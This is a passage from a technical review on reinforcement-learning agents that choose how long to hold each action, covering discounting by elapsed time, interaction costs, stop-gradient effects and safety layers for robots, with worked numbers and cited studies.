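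CTCO integrates the discounted reward over the movement and multiplies the next value by exp(−ρτ), where τ is the movement's duration. Karimi and colleagues observe that the policy decides the discount in practice, because it chooses τ. Earlier work on variable discounts had treated them as a property of the environment. CTCO's policy gradient includes the slope of the critic with respect to duration, so training can lengthen or shorten a movement to raise the critic's estimate.

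When elapsed time is accounted for correctly, holding a command for three seconds has the same value to the agent as choosing it three times for one second each. Karimi and colleagues break such ties by subtracting a constant at every decision, because fewer decisions are easier to learn from. They also add soft actor-critic's entropy bonus once per decision.

An experiment compared CTCO with three other algorithms on three simulated tasks, running each algorithm 30 times for 400 minutes of task time. CTCO performed almost equally well at every control frequency, while the other three algorithms' results varied with the frequency. The discount can't explain these differences, because the other algorithms' discounts were converted to match the control frequency. On a running task with frequent rewards, however, simpler methods did better than CTCO.

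They also trained a real seven-joint arm, with a camera on its wrist, to find a bean bag. Over five runs on each of two versions of the task, CTCO learned better than ordinary soft actor-critic, which explored too little to find the reward. But when someone moved the bean bag quickly, the trained policy could lose track of it, because it can't change a movement once it has begun.

An agent can also choose durations by using a model of the environment. Du, Futoma and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Neural ODEs*, train a neural network to predict how fast the state changes. A numerical solver can then compute the state after any duration, including ones the agent has never tried. They use the model to plan a schedule with fewer decisions while keeping performance close to the best available. With such a model, the agent can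 estimate the harm during a long step before taking it, but an error in the model can place the harm at the wrong time or leave it out.

### Robots that choose how much of a plan to carry out

Two robot-policy methods from 2026 discount by the number of base steps in each chunk. Since all their base steps have the same length, this scales the discount with elapsed time. The two methods differ in how the agent picks the chunk length.

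Zhao and colleagues train their add-on network with PPO and leave the policy that plans the movements unchanged. They prove step invariance for chunks, so their critic needs to estimate only the value of the current state, not a separate value for each possible chunk length.

On a simulated task with three pegs and three holes, the best fixed execution horizon succeeded in 71.5% of trials and the adaptive one in 93.2%. Under the largest random disturbance to the robot's actions, success fell to 37.7% with the fixed horizon and 61.4% with the adaptive one. When two robot arms had to join a needle to a syringe, the adaptive horizon raised success from 10.2% to 29.0%.

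The agent in these tests received a reward only for success. Zhao and colleagues used a discount of 0.997 per base step on their furniture-assembly tasks, so success is worth 0.41 after 300 steps and 0.30 after 400. The agent gains from finishing sooner, and changing the chunk length helps only if it changes whether or when the robot succeeds. As in the shuttle experiments, a failure that causes damage counts no more than any other failure.

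In *ACSAC*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the critic choose the length directly. At each decision, a generator trained on recorded data proposes several plans, typically four with five actions each. The critic then estimates the value of carrying out the first action of each plan, the first two, and so on, and the robot executes whichever of the 20 options has the highest estimated value.

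This comparison works only if the discount depends on elapsed time. Suppose five actions lead to a state worth 0.8, and γ is 0.99 per base step. Choosing all five in one decision is worth 0.99⁵ × 0.8, or 0.76, and so is choosing them one at a time. If γ applied once per decision instead, the single decision would be worth 0.79 and the five separate decisions still 0.76, although the agent takes the same actions. Under this per-decision discount, if the state were worth −0.8, the agent would prefer the five separate decisions.

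Chen and colleagues prove that with the correct discount, values for different lengths are on the same scale. They also tested the trained critic on a task with three cubes. They ran 50 trials with adaptive lengths and 50 with each fixed length from one to five, sorted the decisions by the return that followed, and compared the critic's average predictions with the average returns. These averages roughly matched for all six policies.

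After training first on recorded data and then by trial and error, the adaptive method succeeded 94% of the time in manipulation and 91% in navigation across 40 simulated tasks. The best method with a fixed chunk length reached 86% and 75%. On the tasks with four cubes, however, the adaptive method succeeded 73% of the time, while one fixed-length method reached 77%.

The highest of 20 estimates is often an overestimate. If the 20 options were equally good and the errors independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate would be too high by about 1.9 standard deviations on average. Errors from a single network are correlated, so the real bias is probably smaller. Chen and colleagues suspect this bias is one reason four plans worked better than six or eight on the three-cube tasks. A critic that underestimates the danger of a long chunk would also overestimate its value, and a calibration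 test based on averages could easily miss a rare accident.

### Terms that still count decisions

Neither chunk method adds a fixed reward or charge to a decision, but CTCO does. A constant b added at every decision has a discounted total of

b / (1 − exp(−ρτ))

if the run never ends and every step lasts τ seconds. At ρ = 0.2, three examples give:

| Term added once per decision | Total, 0.05 s steps | Total, 0.4 s steps | Direction of the push |
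|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus of +0.02 | +2.01 | +0.26 | shorter |
| Negative entropy term of −0.02 | −2.01 | −0.26 | longer |
| Interaction cost or short-step penalty of 0.05 | −5.02 | −0.65 | longer |

The entropy bonus can be positive or negative. For continuous actions, entropy depends on the action's units and becomes negative when a policy is precise enough. A normal distribution, for example, has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24. In soft actor-critic, a common default target entropy is minus one for each component of the action, so the bonus penalises every decision. The bonus may therefore favour short steps early in training and long steps later, as the agent's actions become less random.

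If the policy also samples the duration, as in CTCO, part of the entropy comes from the duration. This part rewards a wide spread of durations and so discourages the agent from settling near zero or the maximum.

CTCO's penalty for short steps doesn't measure how short a step is. It subtracts the same amount at every decision, so it works exactly like an interaction cost. Together with the entropy bonus, it adds

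βₑH − βₕ

to each decision, where H is the entropy, βₑ the weight of the bonus and βₕ the penalty. The sum pushes towards short steps if H is greater than βₕ/βₑ, and towards long ones if it is smaller.

A designer can remove the effect of the entropy bonus by applying it per second, as Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou did in their continuous-time theory. Multiplying the bonus by (1 − exp(−ρτ))/ρ at each decision gives the same total at any step length. The same scaling would defeat the purpose of an interaction penalty, which is to make the agent decide less often.

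### Interaction costs and budgets

Treven and colleagues study the effect of an interaction cost without discounting. In their framework, Time-adaptive Control and Sensing (TaCoS), a run has a fixed length, and the agent maximizes its total reward minus a cost for every interaction, in which it observes the state and chooses a new action and its duration. They expect that without this cost, or a cap on the number of interactions, the agent would act as often as the system allows. More frequent feedback can only help an ideal agent, and nothing in the objective would then penalize it.

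A penalty of 0.1 points per interaction reduced the number of interactions in a ten-second pendulum task from 200 to 24. The agent applied full force for long stretches to swing the pendulum up and then made frequent small corrections to balance it. In both the pendulum and a simulated greenhouse, more random disturbance generally led to more interactions.

A simple model shows how the agent balances the charge against the loss from reacting late. Suppose the rate at which a held command loses value grows by k points per second for every second since the last decision. A step of τ seconds then loses kτ²/2. With a charge of c per decision, the average loss per second, ignoring discounting, is

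c/τ + kτ/2

which is smallest at τ = √(2c/k). With c = 0.1 and k = 0.8, the best step lasts half a second. Four times the charge doubles it to one second. The same happens if the reward function captures only a quarter of the harm that a late reaction causes, because k then looks four times smaller than it is. The time-scaled discount can't correct either mistake.

The designer can cap the number of interactions instead of penalizing each one. Treven and colleagues found that an agent with only five interactions could still swing up the pendulum in a five-second run. The advantage of adaptive timing over evenly spaced decisions was largest when the cap was tight. A cap has no effect on step length unless the agent would otherwise make more decisions than it allows, in which case the agent must lengthen some steps. The last command must also last until the run ends, so the agent can't respond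 to a danger that appears after it issues that command.

In TARC, the robot version of this approach, Sukhija and colleagues apply the limit to a discounted count of decisions:

E[Σ γᵗ qₜ] ≤ K/(1 − γ)

where qₜ is 1 if the agent makes a decision at base step t and 0 otherwise, and K is the permitted fraction. Because of the discount, early decisions use up more of the budget than late ones. On their four-legged robot, γ is 0.97 at 50 base steps per second. Counted from the start of a 20-second run, 78% of the total weight falls in the first second. An agent could in principle meet the limit by deciding rarely in that second and as often as it liked afterwards. A designer who wants to limit the average rate over the whole run should count decisions without discounting.

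The robot results show that a robot can make fewer decisions without worse control. In simulation, the four-legged robot earned as much task reward with TARC as with a fixed 50 decisions a second, while making less than half as many decisions a second on average. A fixed rate of 20 decisions a second, close to TARC's average, gave a similar mean reward but less consistent training, with average reward ranging from 21.5 to 31.7 across five training runs, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for TARC. After someone pushed the real robot, its rate rose from about 17 decisions a second to 50, then fell again.

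These tests include rewards for good movement, but Sukhija and colleagues note that TARC has no explicit safety constraint. If the task reward doesn't penalize a dangerous state, the danger gives the agent no reason to make another decision.

Their settings also show that a correctly scaled discount can still give late harm very little weight. For a radio-controlled car with 30 base steps a second, they used γ = 0.9, so a crash two seconds away has a weight of 0.002, whatever step lengths the agent chooses. For the four-legged robot, the corresponding weight is 0.05. Scaling keeps these weights consistent across step lengths, but only a lower discount rate would increase them.

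### The case for discounting once per decision

Some researchers discount once per decision on purpose. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019) do so in *Per-Decision Option Discounting* because otherwise an agent with long options still can't plan further ahead than its ordinary discount allows. If each option counts as one step, the planning horizon grows with the length of the options. With γ = 0.99, lengthening the options from 0.4 seconds to four seconds extends the horizon from 40 seconds to 400.

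"Per-Decision Option Discounting" shows that the discount per option controls a trade-off between bias and variance. A larger discount factor reduces the variance of the estimates, which is surprising because looking further ahead usually makes estimates noisier.

Random durations are one source of variance when the discount scales with elapsed time. Suppose an option always leads to a state worth 100 points, but takes either one second or five with equal probability. At ρ = 0.2, the time-scaled value is 81.9 in the first case and 36.8 in the second, so the agent needs many trials to estimate the average of 59.3. A fixed discount per option gives the same value every time, but it ignores the delay, which is an error if the designer cares about time.

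The elevator experiment in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* seems to support the fixed discount, but its settings make the comparison hard to interpret. The simulator updates every 0.1 seconds, and the agent decides every 328 updates on average. To match a discount of 0.95 per decision, the discount per update should be 0.95^(1/328), or about 0.99984. The paper uses 0.99999, which extends the horizon from about 11 minutes to almost three hours.

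After 20,000 updates, or 33 minutes, a discount of 0.99984 reduces the weight on the next value to 0.04, while the published discount of 0.99999 reduces it only to 0.82. The researchers explain their result by saying that long quiet periods shrink the next value to almost nothing, which fits 0.99984 much better than 0.99999. It isn't clear which discount the agents trained with, so the result is weak evidence against time-scaled discounting in general.

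Discounting once per decision is reasonable if the agent can't change the length of its steps, as with the elevators, or if the designer fixes the options in advance. It is also reasonable as a planning aid if the designer judges the finished policy by a measure that counts time correctly. It can even help with a safety cost when steps are long and the agent can't shorten them, because a late harm then keeps more weight than it would under a time-scaled discount.

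That protection disappears once the agent chooses its own durations, because it can shorten its horizon by taking short steps. A designer could keep the per-decision discount for the task reward and discount the safety cost by elapsed time, with a separate critic for each. The agent could then no longer reduce the discounted cost of a given harm by changing its step length, but the task reward would still affect which step length it chose. In the earlier comparison, a reward of 100 points at ten seconds was worth 13.4 with short steps and 77.8 with long ones. If the agent adds the two critics' values, it would accept up to 64 points of additional safety cost to take the long steps, even though it receives the same reward at the same time.

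## What does stopping the gradient through the discount do?

In the duration derivative, r + ∇V·f − ρV, the term −ρV is the agent's benefit from postponing expected harm. If the software undercounts the penalty or the critic exaggerates future harm, the agent may lengthen its steps solely to shrink the discount factor. A designer could keep the time-scaled discount but not train the policy to change it.

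### One line of code

Suppose a program simulates a step and then calculates how the result would change if the duration τ were slightly different. Machine-learning libraries do this differentiation automatically. They also offer a function, usually called stop-gradient or detach, that returns its input unchanged but makes the library treat it as a constant when differentiating. In pseudocode:

```
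u, τ ← policy(x)
R, x′ ← model(x, u, τ)
J ← R + stop_gradient(exp(−ρτ)) · V(x′)
adjust the policy to raise J
```

Here R is the reward integrated over the step. For a two-second step at ρ = 0.2, the discount factor is 0.67 with or without the stop, so J is the same number. Only its slope with respect to τ changes:

- full derivative: exp(−ρτ) [r + ∇V·f − ρV]
- stopped derivative: exp(−ρτ) [r + ∇V·f]

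Both terms contain the factor exp(−ρτ), which the figures below leave out. Stopping the gradient through the discount removes the term −ρV. When V is negative, this term is positive and pushes an agent that expects harm towards longer steps.

The programmer has to stop the gradient only through the discount factor that multiplies V. Bradtke and Duff's formula for a constant reward rate, r(1 − exp(−ρτ))/ρ, contains the same exponential. If the program reuses the stopped factor in that formula, r also drops out of the derivative with respect to τ, and only the ∇V·f term remains.

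### Four cases

For the earlier state with a constant penalty of 1 point per second, V stays at −5 when ρ = 0.2, and the correct derivative is zero.

If the software integrates the cost, the full derivative is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. Stopping the gradient through the discount removes the +1, which leaves −1. The gradient then includes the added cost of each extra second but not the benefit of postponing the rest of the cost, so training needlessly shortens the agent's steps.

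If the software instead charges a fixed cost per decision, an extra second adds nothing to the charge. With V still at −5, the full derivative is 0 + 0 + 1 = +1, a false incentive to lengthen steps. Stopping the gradient through the discount gives zero, which is correct here only because the omitted cost of the extra second (−1) cancels the omitted effect of the discount (+1). If the current action costs 3 points per second and the policy's usual action costs 1, the correct derivative is −3 + 1 = −2, so the agent should switch soon, but a per-decision charge with the stop still gives zero.

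The table adds two variations, one with a reward instead of a cost and one with a critic that is too pessimistic.

| Situation | Integrated, full | Integrated, stopped | Per decision, full | Per decision, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 per second, V = −5 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 per second, V = +5 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cost of 1 per second, critic estimates −8 | +0.6 | −1 | +1.6 | 0 |

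With integrated reward and cost, stopping the gradient adds an error of ρV to the derivative. The error has the same sign as V, so when V is positive it favors steps that are too long. If a held action has become worse than the policy's choice by 0.5 points per second and V is +5, the full derivative is −0.5 and the agent should end the step. Stopping the gradient changes the derivative to +0.5, so the agent keeps holding the action. A robot that earns high reward from its task can have a positive V even when it is close to danger, where the stop would make it slower to react.

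A designer can accidentally reverse the sign of the error by adding a constant to the reward. If the agent receives an extra 2 points per second whatever it does, its reward rises from −1 to +1 per second and V rises from −5 to +5. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which behaviour is best, and the full derivative stays at zero, but the stopped derivative changes from −1 to +1.

A lower discount rate does not necessarily help either. At ρ = 0.02, the value of the constant-cost state is −50, so ρV is still −1. The error shrinks as ρ falls only if the run ends and V stays bounded. For a ten-second run at the same cost, ρV at the start is −0.86 at ρ = 0.2 and −0.18 at ρ = 0.02.

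Stopping the gradient has a clearer advantage when the critic is too pessimistic. If the critic estimates −8 instead of −5, the full derivative with integrated cost rises to +0.6, and the agent lengthens its steps to postpone harm that exists only in the estimate. The stopped derivative doesn't depend on the level of V, so it stays at −1. Such pessimism can be deliberate, since many algorithms guard against overestimation by training several critics and using the lowest estimate, as *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) does for a fleet of electric vehicles.

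Still, −1 is further from the truth than +0.6. If the critic has the slope of V right, the full derivative is off by ρ times the critic's error, and the stopped derivative is off by ρ times V. The stopped derivative is more accurate only when the critic's error is larger in magnitude than V, which here means an estimate below −10 or above zero. A designer might accept the less accurate derivative because an unnecessarily short step is usually safer than an unnecessarily long one, but this argument works only while V is negative.

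When training treats exp(−ρτ) as a constant, the duration gets the same gradient as it would under a per-decision discount of that size. Stopping the gradient therefore brings back the incentives of the per-decision discount, at least in training. For a harm of 100 that will happen in ten seconds whatever the agent does, V is −13.5 and the stopped derivative is −2.7. One second before the harm, the stopped derivative is −16.4. So when an event will come at a fixed time, the agent again learns to shorten its steps before a harm and lengthen them before a reward.

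All of this is derived from the equation for Q, not taken from a published finding. As of October 2026, four searches of preprints and the web had found no paper or code that stops the gradient through a duration-dependent discount, and so no experiment on what happens when an agent trains this way.

### Which algorithms it affects

Stopping the gradient through the discount matters when an algorithm differentiates the return through a model or simulator, as in the pseudocode. Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not differentiate the return this way.

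*Score-function methods*, which include REINFORCE and PPO, multiply the return by the slope of log π, where π is the probability of the sampled duration. They treat the return as a constant, so no gradient flows through its discount. Sukhija and colleagues use PPO with a time-scaled discount, so stopping the gradient through that discount would change nothing.

The incentive remains, however. In the constant-cost state with a charge of 1 per decision, a step of 0.1 seconds returns −1 − 0.98 × 5, or −5.9, and a step of two seconds returns −4.4. The algorithm compares these returns and learns to prefer the longer step.

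*Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its duration choice with a score function but leaves the discount out of the signal. A small network picks how many frames to repeat an action, and its reward is the estimated value after the repeat minus the estimated value before it. This change in value is much like the ∇V·f left in the table's last column, and it omits both the reward earned during the repeat and the benefit of postponement. An agent that crosses an area with negative rewards to reach a better one would get credit for arriving but no direct penalty for crossing.

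Stopping the gradient also does nothing if the critic takes the duration as an input, as in Karimi and colleagues' CTCO. There, the discount appears only in the critic's training target, the number that the critic learns to predict. The target uses durations the agent has already completed, and the program treats it as a constant anyway. By fitting targets for many durations, the critic learns how the discount changes the value, so the slope that the policy follows includes −ρV. The electric-vehicle system also puts its duration-dependent discount in the target. To remove −ρV from such an algorithm, a designer would have to change what the critic learns.

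Rounding can block the gradient even when a program differentiates through a simulator. Park and colleagues describe a continuous version of FiGAR that divides a chosen duration t by the simulator's time step δ and rounds up to get the number of repeats. As t increases, this number stays constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A discount computed from it has no useful gradient, whether or not the program stops it. The same is true of the incentive that Williams and colleagues describe in their shuttle experiments, because γᴴ⁻¹ depends on a whole number of decisions.

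### Dreamer's continuation weights

The closest precedent comes from Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of their environment and train on trajectories imagined inside it. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained the first version's policy by differentiating value estimates back through the model. Imagined trajectories have a fixed length, so they can continue past the point where the real episode would have ended. In tasks that can end early, the model therefore predicts a discount factor for each imagined state, which is close to zero where the episode is likely to end. Training weights each step by the product of the factors up to that step.

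The weights themselves are necessary. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), one task had episodes of about ten steps while the agent imagined fifteen, and 99.7% of the imagined trajectories ended before the fifteenth. A simple score included rewards from after the ending, in states the model had never trained on. Weighting each step by the probability of reaching it fixed this. Stop-gradient keeps such a weight in the score and blocks only the gradient through it.

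*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which uses the predicted discount to weight each imagined step in the policy's training and to multiply the next value in the return. The program stops the gradient through the training weights. Without the stop, the policy could improve its training score by making bad states count less. The program does not stop the gradient through the discounts in the return, so if the agent expects a value of −5 beyond some state, the policy can still learn to make an ending there more likely.

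DreamerV2 keeps that second gradient, which is the counterpart of −ρV. It is therefore a precedent for stopping the gradient through a weight that only controls training, but not for stopping it through the discount on future value. Its steps also all have the same length, and its predicted discount represents the chance that the episode ends rather than the passage of time.

This gradient exists only in some versions of Dreamer. DreamerV2 can train its policy by differentiating through the model, with a score function, or with a mixture of the two. The score function worked much better on Atari games, and differentiating through the model worked much better for continuous control. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses a score function for both kinds of task in DreamerV3 and stops the gradient around the whole advantage estimate. The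 DreamerV3 code that DuaneNielsen (2023) quotes in a question to its developers also computes its weights from the most likely outcome, continue or end, instead of a probability, which leaves no useful gradient.

PyTorch's documentation for a Dreamer-style training objective covers both kinds of gradient and describes the one through the model as the choice for suitable continuous policies. If such an agent also chose how long to act, stopping the gradient through the discount would affect training only when the gradient through the model is used.

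### An update that follows no objective

Changing part of a gradient can produce an update that is not the gradient of any function. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves this for a different shortcut. The correct gradient of a discounted return weights the decision at step t by γᵗ. Many algorithms discount the rewards that follow each decision but omit this weight, so late decisions count as much in training as early ones.

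Their proof uses a standard test. If a two-parameter update is the gradient of a smooth function, the slope of its first component with respect to the second parameter must equal the slope of its second component with respect to the first. In their example, the agent must choose correctly twice in a row to earn 1 point. The two slopes are equal except for an extra factor of γ in one, so the test fails whenever γ is below 1.

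The same test fails for a stopped discount. Suppose the agent earns nothing during a step, its action u determines the next value V(u), and its duration τ affects only the discount. Then J = exp(−ρτ) V(u), and the stopped update has two components:

- for τ: 0
- for u: exp(−ρτ) V′(u)

The derivative of the update's first component with respect to u is zero. The derivative of the second with respect to τ is −ρ exp(−ρτ) V′(u), which is nonzero unless V′(u) = 0. These derivatives would be equal everywhere if the update were the gradient of a function. No such function exists, so a designer can't describe stopping the gradient as switching to a safer objective.

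Nota and Thomas also give an example in which the shortcut drives the agent towards the worst possible policy, as measured by either the discounted or the undiscounted return. The agent has to use the same action probabilities in every state. Always choosing the first action earns +1, −2 and then +100, and always choosing the second earns −1, +2 and then −100. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts towards the discounted return, but the shortcut still gives the choice at the second state full weight. The 2 points there outweigh the 1 point at the start, so training pushes the agent towards always choosing the second action.

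An update that isn't a gradient can still work. Ordinary temporal-difference learning generally isn't a gradient either, but it converges under known conditions. Nota and Thomas examined eight popular algorithms and found that all of them omit the outer weight, though only one of the eight papers points this out. The algorithms still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats omitting the weight as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Stopping the gradient through the discount has no comparable record of practical success.

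### Removing an incentive on purpose

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop a more deliberate version of the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They want to keep an agent from using certain parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as a means to an end. They diagram how an action affects the reward and cut every path that runs through a protected part. The agent then chooses actions by their effect along the remaining paths.

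In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. With a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates each action as if the person stayed put, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

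Stopping the gradient through the discount resembles Farquhar and colleagues' method in that it cuts the path from duration to discount to return. But their method replaces the protected quantity with a value that doesn't depend on the agent's action, whereas the stopped factor is still exp(−ρτ) for the duration the agent chose. A long duration would therefore keep its advantage in an algorithm that compares the returns of different durations.

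The designer could cut the path fully by computing the discount from a default duration, say 0.4 seconds, regardless of how long the agent acts. Every decision would then carry the same discount factor, exp(−0.08), or about 0.92. This per-decision discount lets the agent reduce the weight of a harm that occurs at a fixed time by taking many short steps before it.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended side effects are harmless, a property they call stability. In their simulation of a system that recommends articles, users' interests shift towards whatever they see. Removing the system's incentive to manipulate users reduced the change in their preferences, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Step duration is unlikely to be stable in this sense. An agent may still take long steps because each decision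 carries a fixed penalty, for example, and a robot that can't react for two seconds is dangerous whatever the reason.

### Alternatives

Integrating the cost removes the false incentive itself and makes stopping the gradient unnecessary, as long as the critic is accurate. Some evidence suggests that it also improves gradients in general. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports that algorithms that accounted for the dynamics and cost between time steps did much better than a discrete-time algorithm, and attributes the gap to a more accurate policy gradient. Those experiments used a fixed time step, so they don't test an agent that chooses its own.

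A maximum duration works with any algorithm, but it doesn't change the direction of the incentive. In the case with a derivative of +1, training would push the duration up to the maximum. With a maximum of 0.4 seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel at most 40 centimetres before it could react. A designer who also stops the gradient needs a minimum duration too, because stopping the gradient pushes towards ever shorter steps when V is negative.

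A separate critic for safety cost, with no discount, has no −ρV term. Suppose the robot has ten seconds left beside the edge of the loading dock and incurs 1 point of safety cost per second. Each second it holds its action adds 1 point to the cost incurred and removes 1 point from the cost remaining, so the derivative with respect to step length is zero. It remains zero if the critic overestimates the remaining cost by the same amount everywhere, because only the slope of the estimate matters. Stopping the gradient through the discount also makes the derivative insensitive to a constant error, but it biases the derivative.

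This critic requires a finite total cost, and its input must include how much of the run remains if the cost depends on that. The cost must also be integrated over time, because a cost counted once per decision favours long steps even without a discount.

Leaving out the discount also removes any preference about timing. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a predictable system that must reach a target without failing. The undiscounted value is 1 if the system arrives safely and 0 if it doesn't, however long it takes. With a discount factor β per step, the value of safe arrival after N steps is βᴺ, so the best policy is the one that arrives soonest. A designer who wants the system to be quick can encourage speed through the task reward, which has its own discounted critic. The −ρV term then remains for the task reward, where it represents the real loss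 from delay.

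## What can go wrong between two decisions?

A long step has the right value if the designer integrates the cost over it, scales the discount by elapsed time and has an accurate critic. But the robot still can't change its command until the step ends. If a person walks in front of the robot just after a decision, it travels 40 centimetres before it begins to brake if its steps last 0.4 seconds, compared with 5 centimetres if they last 0.05 seconds. Almost none of this difference comes from discounting, because at ρ = 0.2 a collision 0.4 seconds away still has 92% of its full weight.

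An accurate critic accounts for such surprises to the extent that they occurred in training, but it averages over them. If a longer step usually earns a little more but in rare cases injures someone, it can still have the higher average.

### A violation that nobody records

The robot has to stay at least half a metre from obstacles and incurs 3 points per second when it comes closer. It holds its course for 0.4 seconds and passes a pillar on the way. From 0.1 to 0.3 seconds into the step, it is too close. The correct cost, discounted to the start of the step, is

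∫ from 0.1 to 0.3 of 3 exp(−0.2t) dt ≈ 0.58

If the software measures the distance only when the agent makes a decision, it finds the robot far enough away at both 0 and 0.4 seconds. It records a cost of zero, and no discount can correct that, because any weight times zero is zero. A researcher who counted the share of decisions at which the robot was too close would also get zero, although the robot broke the rule for half of the step.

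An agent that chooses its own durations also chooses when the checks happen, and training reinforces any habit that puts one check before the pillar and the next one after it. If the timing of violations had nothing to do with the agent's decisions, missing some of them would do no harm on average. A check every 0.4 seconds would find half of all 0.2-second violations, and a penalty of 1.2 points for each one found (3 points per second for 0.4 seconds) would give the correct average of 0.6 points before discounting.

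The designer can avoid missing violations by checking for them independently of decisions, at intervals no longer than the shortest violation that matters. A simulator with physics steps of 0.005 seconds would register this one about 40 times. The agent would then learn from the correct cost, but recording the violation does not stop the robot from passing too close in the first place.

### How errors grow while a command is held

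Some systems drift away from safety on their own. *Learning When to Act*, the May 2026 study whose safety layer limits how far an agent can lengthen its steps, includes a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The further the pendulum leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. For small angles its motion follows the linearised equation

angular acceleration = 15θ + 3u

where θ is the lean and u the motor's torque. Without any torque, a lean of 1 degree grows to 1.02 degrees in 0.05 seconds, 2.5 degrees in 0.4 seconds and 24 degrees in one second.

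Feedback can push the pendulum further from upright if the motor holds each command for too long. The study's standard controller sets the torque to −10.92 times the lean minus 2.88 times the speed of rotation. When it updates every 0.05 seconds, errors eventually shrink by about 16% per update, but at 0.4 seconds each correction lasts so long that the pendulum swings past upright and the error grows about 3.5-fold per update. In the linearised equation, the controller becomes unstable once the interval reaches roughly 0.25 seconds.

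Control engineers have two established ways of choosing when to update, and *Learning When to Act* cites a 2012 introduction to both by Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada. In *event-triggered control*, a monitor continuously checks the state and triggers a new command when some condition holds, for example when the lean has changed by half a degree since the last update. In *self-triggered control*, the controller predicts at each update how long its new command will remain acceptable and sets the time of the next update. The sensors can be idle in between, but if the prediction is wrong, the controller can't respond until the next update. An agent that chooses a duration together with its action is a self-triggered controller.

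Many triggering rules rely on a *Lyapunov function*, a number L(x) that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, much like the stored energy of a spring. If L keeps falling, the system settles. The classical self-triggered rule in the study picks the longest interval τ for which the predicted state satisfies

L(x(τ)) ≤ exp(−μτ) L(x(0))

where μ is the rate at which L should fall. This rule compares the start of the interval with its end, so it doesn't limit what happens in the middle.

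When a system holds each command until the next decision, a safety condition has to cover every moment of the interval. The simplest condition assumes that the distance to danger shrinks by at most v metres per second, and so by at most vτ metres during a step of τ seconds. With v = 1, the robot, which needs one metre to brake, may start a 0.4-second step only if the obstacle is at least 1.4 metres away, and a 0.05-second step only if it is at least 1.05 metres away. Around people, v must include their speed as well as the robot's, and the margin has to allow for their movement while the robot brakes.

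### Learned timing under a safety layer

In *Learning When to Act*, the agent chooses an input and one of eight intervals at each decision. The intervals run from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds for the pendulum and from 0.04 to 0.32 seconds for the other three simulated systems: a cart balancing a pole, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and a drone that moves in three dimensions. The task is always to stay near one resting position for 50 seconds. Part of the reward is for stability, and another part, scaled by a weight w, grows with the recent average interval.

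Before a command takes effect, the safety layer predicts the critical angle q at the end of the chosen interval:

q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈

Here q̇ is the angle's speed and q̈ is its acceleration according to a linearised model. If the prediction exceeds a limit (8.6 degrees for the pendulum), the layer replaces the agent's input and interval with the standard controller's command and the shortest interval. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. During training, the agent loses 100 points for each override and 1,000 points if the system leaves its permitted range.

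The researchers compared this agent with the classical trigger, an agent trained without the safety layer, and one with a soft penalty instead. The soft penalty uses the same prediction as the safety layer but only subtracts points, and its weight rises while predicted violations exceed 1% of decisions. The table gives mean intervals in seconds.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Flat drone | 3D drone |
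|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest interval allowed | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Classical trigger | 0.202 | 0.212 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Learned, with safety layer | 0.385 | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.302 |
| Learned, without safety layer | 0.266 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.310 |
| Learned, with soft penalty | 0.304 | 0.149 | 0.188 | 0.312 |
| Angle over the limit, soft penalty | 8% | 0% | 35% | 0% |

With the safety layer, the learned intervals were 1.9, 1.5 and 3.5 times as long as the classical ones on the first three systems. These figures are averages over three training runs, using the best version of each policy that the researchers saved during training. Each learned result for the 3D drone comes from a single run. By the end of training, the average intervals on the first three systems had fallen to 0.343, 0.150 and 0.151 seconds, so the cart-pole agent finished with a shorter average interval than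 the classical trigger.

Longer intervals also meant looser control. According to the study's figures, the pendulum's root-mean-square lean over a run was about 4.9 degrees with a learned policy that averaged 0.397 seconds between decisions, compared with about 0.2 degrees with the classical trigger.

Removing the safety layer shortened the intervals on three systems and roughly doubled the tilt of the 3D drone. The researchers removed the 100-point penalty along with the overrides, so this test doesn't show which of the two led the agent to choose long intervals.

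The soft penalty worked poorly on the first three systems, which used DQN, but as well as the safety layer on the 3D drone, which used soft actor-critic. Its failures may therefore be partly due to DQN. Still, they illustrate a general weakness of limits on average cost, such as a discounted cost budget, which let low-cost moments offset high-cost ones, whereas an override acts on each decision separately.

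### Is it the adaptive timing?

The researchers also ran the standard controller at a fixed interval equal to the learned policy's average interval. On the first three systems, with intervals of 0.397, 0.317 and 0.290 seconds, runs failed after an average of 1.1 to 2.4 seconds. The 3D drone crashed after 0.39 seconds. The researchers conclude that adaptive timing, not the lower average rate, makes long intervals safe.

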